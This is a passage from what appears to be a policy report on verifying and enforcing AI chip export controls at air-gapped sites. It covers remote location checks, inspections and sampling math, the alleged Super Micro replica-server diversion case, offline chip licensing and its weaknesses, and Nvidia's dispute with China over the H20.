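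Isolation disrupts vendor support more. Nvidia's standard contract offers a first response within four hours, security patches and direct access to its engineers. An isolated customer can still call, but Nvidia cannot inspect the faulty machine over a network, and a secret site may not be allowed to send out its error logs. This matters less to a smuggler, who is unlikely to ask for help with a diverted chip.

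A lack of fresh data is a problem mainly for systems that answer questions about current events or act on the web. A training run can do without fresh data, and the trained model is easy to move off the cluster by hand. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

An intelligence agency, armed force or state laboratory whose users work on site therefore loses little by isolating its cluster. A company that wants to train a large model with its own staff also loses fairly little, as long as it has other chips on which to serve the finished model to the public. It could train the model in isolation on diverted chips and serve customers on lawfully bought or domestic ones. Neoclouds, a common kind of buyer, would lose much more and so have a reason to stay connected, but that gives little protection against the users that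 worry export-control officials most.

An operator can also escape remote checks without a full air gap. A firewall that blocks the landmark servers and Nvidia's telemetry addresses would produce the same silence, while customers inside the country kept using the cluster over a domestic network. The operator would keep its revenue and could still download most updates through another machine. But it would leave customer accounts and network traffic that an investigator might find, if the local authorities allowed an investigation.

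### Brief scheduled connections

As a compromise, an air-gapped cluster could connect for an hour every month to reply to the landmark servers. The pings take little time. If a landmark sends each chip 20 pings and each reply takes 5 milliseconds, one chip needs a tenth of a second, and 10,000 chips need about 17 minutes even if they are pinged one after another. Before connecting, the operator could pause its work and remove secret files from the servers. A single session would be less reliable than readings spread over several days, because congestion might spoil it, but repeating the session could fix that.

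The idea has merit for ordinary companies, because a missed appointment is much harder to explain innocently than an open-ended silence. In the worked example, a smaller share of lawful chips would be silent, so the remaining silence would be stronger evidence of diversion. However, a fixed monthly date would leave operators weeks between sessions to ship servers elsewhere and bring them back, although few would find that worthwhile for thousands of machines. Giving short notice of each session would help, such as the day or two that owners would have to answer a random return request.

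High-security sites have good reasons to refuse a monthly connection. A cluster that connects every month is no longer air-gapped under NIST's definition. Malware brought in on a drive could wait for the connection and then send out the data it had collected. A link running at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center, can carry 4.5 terabytes in an hour, more than twice the size of the trillion-weight model. A filter that let through only short signed messages would reduce the possible leak to almost nothing, but the site's security would then depend on the filter having no flaws, which is the kind of dependence an air gap is meant to avoid.

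The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that opposes the Chip Security Act, raises two objections to location checks in general. Attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where chips in military and other critical systems are. They might also use the flaw to disrupt or disable the chips. The first objection has limited force for a declared site, because the US authorities already have its address, although a defense ministry may not want to confirm when its cluster is running. The second is more serious for an air-gapped site than for a connected one, because the check would create a route for attack where none existed. A foreign ministry would also be opening that route to a server controlled by an American company or a contractor approved by the US government.

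Staff could instead carry the landmark's random number into the site on a drive and bring out the chip's signed reply. This would avoid any network connection but make the timing useless for locating the chip. If the reply can take a day, the chip could be anywhere within half a day's flight, or about 10,000 km. The signature would show only that the chip, or a copy of its key, still works and that the operator can reach it. The exchange might expose an operator who had sold the chips and lost touch with the buyer, but not one who was using them in another country.

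## What can inspectors find where no signal reaches?

An inspector can count the chips in an offline data center, read their serial numbers and check that they work. Avellar and Grunewald and CSET both give such visits a supporting role. Overseers would use pings to monitor connected chips cheaply, and inspectors would travel only when a reading looked wrong or an export was especially risky. Offline sites produce no readings, so overseers need other grounds for choosing which ones to inspect.

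### Visits, cameras and chips sent by courier

Before the on-site inspection that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator sends its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list and take photographs that record the time and place. They then report any discrepancies to BIS, which can consider them when the license comes up for renewal. Even without a good list, inspectors would notice if a company had bought 20,000 chips but its building had room for only 2,000.

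Fixed cameras can watch a site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and a UN commission once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that prove their identity with a key in their hardware. Each camera would be in view of another, which would record anyone who covered or moved it. An operator might still replace the live video with AI-generated video of a full server room. Laser scanners that detect movement around the racks would make this harder, because the operator would have to fool both systems at once.

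The cameras need no connection to the cluster, so it stays air-gapped. They can use their own line to the outside, or send pictures through an outbound data diode while an auditor gives instructions by telephone. They could also record to a sealed box, and an inspector would collect the recordings on the next visit.

A video walkthrough needs no installed equipment. An employee carries a camera through the building, and the auditor tells the employee where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code or open a particular server to confirm that the picture is live. The camera also attaches signed times and locations to its footage. But the auditor sees only what the camera points at, and a determined operator could feed the camera false satellite signals and give the tour in another building.

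A random return request brings the chip to the inspector. BIS names a chip by its serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there examine the chip before BIS returns it. Avellar and Grunewald take the idea from CNAS (2023) and suggest that BIS lend owners replacement chips while theirs are away. They would start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

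Return requests, which set a short deadline for producing a chip, work for an air-gapped cluster without anyone entering the building. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but this is weaker evidence near China. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler who had to produce one chip could probably fetch it from Shenzhen in time. Producing 50 chips from 50 different servers would be much harder, especially if those servers were busy with a customer's training run.

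The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings and their qualitative assessments of the costs. The last column adds the objection that a classified site's operator would likely raise.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access | Cost | Likely objection from a classified site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, mostly labor | Outsiders enter the secure area |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Lower than visits | Pictures of the site leave it continuously |
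| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than visits | Pictures leave the site during the tour |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | No inspector travel, but embassies need secure storage and trained staff | Hardware leaves the site |

A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and professional smuggling brokers would all find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated evader can get around it.

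### What a classified site could accept

Video is probably the hardest method for a classified site to accept, because it could reveal the site's staff, its layout and when its machines are busy. Return requests avoid that, but security rules may forbid releasing hardware that has processed secrets. A chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the circuit board also has small permanent memories for firmware, and a security officer would want proof that nothing secret remained in them.

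A visit needs the most access on Avellar and Grunewald's scale, yet it may be the easiest of the four for a secret site to accept. The host can insist on inspectors with security clearances, escort them, cover the screens and let them take away only a list of results. An allied defense ministry might agree to those terms, but a Chinese military laboratory almost certainly would not, and no inspection method solves that problem.

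Inspectors could also run attestation on the spot. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming the result with attestation of a powered-on chip. The inspector would replace the landmark server, giving the chip a random number and checking the signature it returns. Nvidia's identity check runs online, so the company would have to supply its public keys in a form an inspector could carry.

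The inspector's laptop would not have to connect to the cluster. If the chip signed only the random number, the signature would be about 100 bytes long, short enough for the site's own machine to display as a square barcode. The inspector could scan the barcode, then check the signature outside the secure area.

An inspector standing next to the server doesn't need to measure its distance, but the reply might still come from somewhere else. A dishonest operator could install an ordinary computer that secretly forwards the number to a real chip in another country. The inspector could prevent this by unplugging the server's network cables and checking it for radios. Finding a working outside connection would also show that the site isn't air-gapped. A fake chip with a stolen key could still pass, so the inspector could also give the machine a large calculation that only a real chip of the declared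 model could finish in time.

Disconnecting a server for one of these tests can stop a whole training run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. Operators will therefore want inspectors to test as few servers as possible.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips on a site's list is missing, and the inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick lands on a chip that is present with probability 1 − f. The inspector misses the gap only if every pick does so, which gives:

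chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The formula is nearly exact for large sites. At small ones, inspectors need fewer checks than it predicts because they do not pick the same chip twice. If 5 of 500 chips are missing, about 225 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, while the formula predicts 299.

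The size of a large site hardly affects the number of checks. An inspector needs about 299 to detect a 1% loss, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. At five minutes per chip, that takes one inspector about 25 hours, or three working days. Larger sites therefore need less inspection time per chip, but they also give a patient smuggler more to take, because 1% of the larger site is 1,000 chips.

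Chips can also be missing from a site that has diverted none. At the American supercomputing center's rate, about 0.45% of a site's chips would fail in a year. If the site removed them without updating its list, 299 checks would find at least one chip missing about 74% of the time. Inspectors therefore need to see repair records, and ideally the failed chips, before they treat a missing chip as diverted.

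The calculation depends on the inspector choosing the serial numbers and the operator not knowing them in advance. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's on-site audits need only be "periodic" and that a warned operator could move incriminating objects away. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about notice is sound. But when chips have been diverted, the evidence is usually that they are missing, so a warned operator would be more likely to bring something in, such as chips borrowed from another site. Inspectors could counter this by visiting both sites on the same day.

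An operator can also show the inspector a fake. If a replica passes a check with probability p, the formula becomes:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f × (1 − p))^n

If 5% of the chips are missing and have been replaced by replicas that pass inspection nine times out of ten, the chance that 60 checks reveal a missing chip falls from 95% to 26%. If the replicas always pass, the chance is zero however many chips the inspector checks.

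### The Super Micro case

Federal prosecutors in New York allege that smugglers used replicas in this way on a huge scale. In March 2026, the prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server builder: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

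The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers with advanced Nvidia chips and claimed to be their end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without a license. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

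As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly responded by arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it seem the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases.

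The conspirators also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in the buyer's warehouses. Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025, and the group reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, put them on the replicas, and packed the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

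Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty. By the time Sun pleaded guilty, the court had moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

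On December 8, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao's companies placed orders on behalf of customers in China and a company called Megaspeed, and concealed who the servers were for. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives, and prosecutors have not yet proved their case against them or Liaw. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

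If the allegations are true, reading more serial numbers would not have helped, because the group had put plausible serial number stickers on the replicas. Switching on a single server would probably have exposed the replicas. This is harder in a warehouse than in a data center, because a server with eight AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts and needs suitable power and cooling. Inspectors could bring a few randomly chosen servers to a test bench, or return once the owner has installed the servers.

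Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works, check the labels for tampering and verify the identity of everyone who meets them. Their "high" rating for on-site inspections is reasonable for a visit that includes those steps, but too generous for one that relies on stickers. Fixed cameras also look more useful in this case than their "medium" rating suggests, since one filmed the preparations while no inspector was there. Such footage helps only if someone outside the scheme sees it.

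### Who would carry out the inspections

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. That has to cover licensing and enforcement for many goods besides chips, and it is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not close the agency's resource gap. Transformer says BIS's resources are so limited that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

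Inspections might still be affordable if they covered only sites declared to be offline. Suppose there are 200 such sites, and three inspectors spend three days at each one twice a year. That takes 3,600 working days, or 18 full-time inspectors at 200 days each. Doubling the number to allow for travel and reports gives 36 inspectors, who would cost about $11 million a year at $300,000 each. All of these inputs are invented, and the cost would rise quickly if ordinary companies declared their clusters offline to avoid pings. But the estimate suggests that for a small group of sites, permission to enter may be a bigger obstacle than money.

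Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors to do much of the work. BIS would accredit the firms and could require an exporter to arrange audits as a condition of a license. No such accreditation exists yet, but another IAPS report from March 2026 sets out the proposal in detail. Private firms could hire local specialists and expand faster than a government agency. They might also get in more easily, because an operator can admit an auditor under an ordinary contract, whereas a visit by US officials may need the host government's consent. At a classified site, US officials would probably get in more easily, since a defense ministry is likely to trust an allied official more than a commercial firm.

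As the allegation about a "friendly" auditor suggests, the main risk is that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random and sending its own officers to repeat a few of their inspections. An auditor found to have approved a warehouse full of replicas could then lose its accreditation.

### Finding a site that nobody has declared

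Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, a careful officer could have found that the servers were missing from the warehouse, but could not have learned there which buildings in China held them.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of particular declared sites. The agency then moved to what it calls a state-level approach, in which it considers a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities and adapts its inspections accordingly.

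For chips, a similar approach could begin with a national balance. If a country had imported 100,000 controlled chips and inspectors could account for 85,000 at known sites or in repair records, they would know how many were unaccounted for and which buyers to question, but not where the remaining 15,000 were. This would work best in a country that received its chips legally, because smuggled chips do not appear in its import records.

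Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centers. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to detect, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They also expect better distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model, to let many smaller sites do the work of a large one. That last concern is less serious for air-gapped sites, because an operator who split a cluster among several buildings would have to link them and so give up some of the isolation.

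Electricity use is the most obvious physical clue. An advanced AI chip uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 10,000 chips need about 15 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes. A utility would notice a new customer of that size. But 500 chips need only 750 kilowatts, which could be mistaken for a small factory's demand. Foreign investigators would also struggle to get customers' bills from a Chinese utility.

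Satellite images can show a new substation, rows of cooling units or heat from a roof. They are most useful for large, purpose-built sites and much less useful for a cluster inside an existing data center or industrial plant. They cannot show which chips a building contains. China has many lawful data centers, some with American chips that BIS has approved, so finding another one is not evidence of a violation.

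Inspectors can narrow the search by tracking purchases. A large cluster needs transformers, cooling equipment and high-speed network switches, and a company that buys all of these without declaring a data center is worth investigating. But the same sellers have many ordinary customers, and a careful buyer can split its orders among several firms.

People who know about a site may be the best source. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. A secret cluster needs electricians, network engineers, drivers and managers, and any of them could reveal its address. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, brokers, executives of the buyer and a logistics company coordinated over encrypted messaging apps. Patel notes that a guilty plea such as Sun's often produces a cooperating witness, and someone who had arranged the deliveries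 might know where in China the servers went.

Knowing an address in China would still not let American inspectors enter the building. The UN commission worked in Iraq under Security Council resolutions that followed Iraq's defeat in a war, and BIS has no comparable right in China. BIS could use the address to refuse licenses and penalize suppliers, but this would not stop the chips from running.

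## Could a chip enforce its license without a connection?

Offline licensing would make diverted chips stop by themselves, even in a building that no inspector can enter. A chip would work only while it held a valid signed license, which would expire unless the issuer renewed it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that the chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. He compares the design to a deadman's switch, like the one that brakes a train when the driver lets go. An operator can escape a location check by cutting the network, but the chip would still stop unless its license was renewed.

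These permissions are separate from export licenses, although BIS could issue both.

### How a signed permission works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that runs in the chip's firmware. The issuer, probably a regulator, signs each permission with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key stored in its firmware. Each permission is a small file with its own serial number, the chip's ID and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample file allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

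When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a permission file. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the file names this chip, and that the file's serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then records the serial number in protected memory, adds the file's allowance to a meter, and begins work. The meter counts down with each cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds another permission file.

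The license check happens inside the machine. Petrie suggests that the operator of an air-gapped site collect the chips' IDs and send them to the issuer, by email if necessary. A courier can then bring in the signed license files on a drive. *Near-Term Enforcement* proposes measuring licenses in clock cycles, partly because every AI chip can count them. A disconnected chip also has no reliable way to tell the date, because the owner controls the server's clock.

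The record of used permissions needs strong protection, because an owner who could erase it could reuse one file forever. Petrie proposes storing it in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at every start and wait for the issuer to sign it. This would need no protected record, but at an air-gapped site someone would have to carry the number out and the permission back at every restart.

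### 10,000 chips on 90-day permissions

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips and each permission covers 90 days of continuous running. The issuer signs about 40,000 permissions a year, and couriers bring them in four deliveries. If each file takes up 500 bytes, a delivery is only 5 megabytes. Someone who diverts the cluster gets at most 90 days of use from it, if they take it just after a renewal, and 45 days on average if they take it at a random time.

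If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, the cluster performs about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The diverter could therefore complete a large training run before the chips stopped. Permissions lasting 30 days would reduce the total to about 10^25 operations, but would require twelve deliveries a year and make a late courier more likely to stop lawful work.

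Restarts are another difficulty because, in Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. It would be sensible for an operator to keep spare permissions on site, but each spare gives a diverter another 90 days of use. Restarting once a week would use 260 permissions per chip over five years, perhaps more than the fuses could record. To discourage hoarding, the issuer could withhold a chip's next permission until it received a report, signed by the chip, that the previous one had been used.

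A signed license does not reveal where the chip is. A front company in Malaysia could keep applying for renewals and email the license files to Shenzhen. The signature also does not prove that the issuer chose its customer well. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

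Offline licensing is therefore a way to respond to a diversion that somebody has already discovered. It would work well against thieves, because the owner would report the loss and the issuer would stop signing new permissions. It needs help from inspectors to work against a dishonest buyer. For example, the issuer could renew permissions only after a random on-site check of the chips.

### Meters, fixed sets and limits on links

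A use meter without a permission system records a chip's use but cannot restrict it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists quantities a meter could record, including clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to other chips. Some of these give hints about the kind of work. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests that many of them are training or running one model together. A meter works behind an air gap if an inspector comes to read it. It could reveal that a supposedly idle cluster had been busy for months, but not the purpose of the work.

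The H100 already has counters for many of these quantities. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because firmware can access them and engineers designed them for debugging.

With fixed sets, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with the other chips in its authorized set. A smuggler who removes a few chips from several sets therefore cannot combine them into a fast new cluster, but one who takes a whole set keeps its full performance. Fixed sets also complicate repairs. At the failure rate of the American supercomputing center mentioned earlier, a set of 128 chips would lose one about every 21 months, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to authorize a replacement securely.

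Link limits restrict how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text answers to users but would obstruct a training run spread over many groups. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending 2 terabytes of corrections for a trillion-weight model would take 33 minutes. Doing so after each of 10,000 training steps would take about 230 days.

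Newer training methods exchange corrections less often. If the groups exchanged them only once every 100 steps, the same transfers would take a little over two days. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues describe another way around the limit, using a few compromised devices as bridges between groups. Compromising a few devices would be cheaper than defeating offline licensing, which requires an attack on every chip the smuggler wants to use.

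The table compares the designs. None of them reveals a chip's location or its user.

| Design | Does it work across an air gap? | What does it reveal or restrict about use? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Yes, with permissions carried in | Restricts the total amount | Firmware version proposed; stronger versions need new chips |
| Use meter | Yes, if someone reads it on site | Reveals the amount and hints at the type | Counters exist; tamper-resistant meters need research |
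| Fixed set | Yes | Restricts which chips can work together at full speed | Enforced version does not exist |
| Link limit | Yes | Slows work spread across groups | External limits are closer than limits inside chips |

### What exists and how long the rest would take

Companies already sell hardware with functions that customers must pay to unlock. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which does this for Intel's processors. Nvidia lets customers carry licenses for its virtual-machine software into isolated sites, and in 2021 it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming chips. These examples show that paid activation and built-in limits are commercially possible, but they provide much less evidence about whether a limit would hold against an owner with a laboratory and thousands of valuable chips.

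In 2024, Petrie estimated that a chip maker could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and deploy it within a year. He based this on public documents suggesting that the H100 has the necessary security features, though he could not tell how much protected memory was free. Two years later, Ansari rated licensing as near-term if it builds on existing commercial security features, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. Licensing that could resist a state with physical access still requires research and development.

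New hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one type of retrofit, a secure processor attached to an existing chip. They think engineers could design and test one in less than two years. The owner would have to let someone install it, so it could protect a known cluster but not recover one that had disappeared. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that older chips would keep running for years with few or no such controls.

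Researchers are still working on how a chip should slow down when its permission expires. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one type of on-chip memory to an eighth reduced performance by 80% when the chip was processing a user's prompt but had almost no effect when it was generating the answer. Adding delay to the same memory mainly slowed answer generation. A designer would need to combine restrictions to slow both tasks. Ma and Forzani's proposal would add fewer than about 10,000 small storage circuits to the chip, a negligible number, but they tested it only in simulation and only for running models, not training them.

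### Could the owner break the lock?

Chip security usually protects the owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. An attacker might disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment to make it skip the signature check, or tamper with the signals that feed the meter. Petrie expects such attacks on the firmware-based version to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

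A software flaw would be a worse problem, because an attacker who found one could use it on every chip with little extra effort. Chip makers can prevent chips from installing older firmware, but they cannot make a diverted cluster install a newer version. If the cluster's last update contained a flaw, an attacker could exploit it for as long as the chips worked.

Petrie's later design spreads the lock across the chip. It adds thousands of small circuits, each of which performs a simple but essential task, such as directing data left or right. Each circuit needs its own permission, so defeating one leaves the others in place. Ten thousand of them would occupy about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. The circuits would check permissions with a public key, so they would contain no secret worth extracting. Location checks, by contrast, depend on a secret key inside the chip.

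He designed these circuits mainly to withstand a secret, non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion. An open attack by a state would be harder to withstand, and nobody has yet built the circuits and tried to break them.

The stronger design is also less convenient for a secret site. Its allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, and the circuits then produce fresh random numbers for the issuer to sign. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes per chip, or 100 megabytes for 10,000 chips. He acknowledges that air-gapped sites may worry about leaks, which would be reasonable because a security officer cannot tell random numbers from encrypted secrets by looking at them. With the firmware version, only a list of chip IDs has to leave the site, plus short usage reports if the issuer wants to prevent hoarding.

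Another defense is an enclosure that erases keys or disables the chip when someone opens it. It would have to let out the heat from a chip drawing hundreds of watts and avoid false alarms. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have almost three a day.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. That standard is sensible only where inspectors can visit. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga advises against relying on these features to make exports to China or Russia safe. He would instead allow more exports to neutral or allied countries if the chips had these features.

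### What if someone steals the signing key?

A thief with the issuer's private key could sign unlimited permissions, and every chip that trusted the key would accept them. If the lock is in firmware, the issuer could send connected chips an update that switches them to a new key, but a diverted, disconnected cluster would never receive it. If the public key is built into the circuit, as in Petrie's later design, even a cooperative owner cannot replace it.

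The issuer could limit the damage from a stolen key by using different keys for different batches. With 20 keys for a million chips, each stolen key would unlock 50,000. The issuer could also require signatures from several organizations, so that a thief would have to steal more than one key. Keys could also be lost. If every copy of a key disappeared, the lawful chips that depend on it would stop working when their last permissions ran out. Backups reduce that risk, but they also give thieves more places to steal a key from.

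*Resourced Authority* (2026) treats whoever holds the signing key as having authority over the chips. Petrie would not give that authority to chip makers, because a company might be reluctant to refuse a renewal for fear of losing a customer. He would let them distribute permissions signed by a regulator. A group of governments could share the authority instead, though Ansari finds no detailed design for this.

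### Hospitals, power cuts and foreign buyers

In its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues against controls that can disable a chip. Its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic systems, and it argues that a built-in control would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compares buying a chip with a kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

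Offline licensing avoids part of this objection because there is no remote stop command for a hacker to send, and the owner would know about the limit from the start. A regulator could also confine the licensing requirement to large clusters of data-center chips, leaving out hospital scanners. But a single dispute with the issuer, closed border or faulty circuit could still stop a lawful system that nobody had attacked.

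Designers can soften the failure by having chips warn the operator weeks ahead, hold an emergency permission or slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a 2024 design from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then have the computing power of 100, perhaps enough to keep an essential service going. Ma and Forzani's deepest cuts left 20%. At that level, the cluster would have the power of 2,000 chips, which a smuggler might still find useful. A longer grace period also helps both lawful and unlawful owners.

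For foreign governments, the political risk may matter more. A ministry that bought licensed chips would depend on the issuer's goodwill every few months, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Shared signing might reassure some of them. Others might accept the condition in exchange for chips they could not otherwise buy, which is the bargain Burga proposes. A buyer with a good alternative would have less reason to agree. Transformer reports the concern that American tracking requirements could make Huawei's chips more attractive, though Huawei was still well behind in quality and scale in 2025.

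Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that location pings neither read data nor stop a chip, and that the bill does not require kill switches. This is a good defense of pings, but it does not apply to offline licensing, which is meant to stop chips.

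### The H20 dispute

The trust problem became public on July 31, 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market, and the Trump administration had recently reversed an effective ban on its sale. In its statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives in English, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.

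According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. It did not identify a particular flaw. The claim about tracking had some basis, because researchers had demonstrated location checks on the H100. The claim about remote shutdown is much harder to support, because off-switches for AI chips still need research, according to the engineering literature.

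*Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) reported the next day that Nvidia had denied its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. In a longer statement on August 5, Nvidia denied that kill switches existed and rejected them on principle.

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by August 12 sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security fears may not have been the only reason, since Beijing also wanted to depend less on foreign chips. Still, American proposals had given the regulator an argument against the H20, even though Nvidia said the chip had neither feature.

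The dispute has not been publicly resolved, and the licensed trade later shifted to the H200. Nvidia has become more willing to help track chips, but it repeated its position on kill switches when it presented Fleet Intelligence.

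## How much does disconnection weaken chip controls in practice?

No exported AI chip yet stops working when its license lapses, so a diverted chip is still useful in a disconnected cluster. Researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers have moved into China, but there is no public estimate of how many are offline. Most buyers in known cases are businesses, which have less reason than an army to isolate their machines. But the buyers most likely to isolate their machines are also the least likely to appear in any record. The lack of an estimate matters less for location pings than it might seem, because even the operator of a well-connected cluster in China has no reason to let its chips respond to an American server.

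### How many chips have reached China

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's.

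Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. It based the first on indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second method, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added chips that buyers smuggle in without a dealer. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

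The case method depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators detect. In simplified form:

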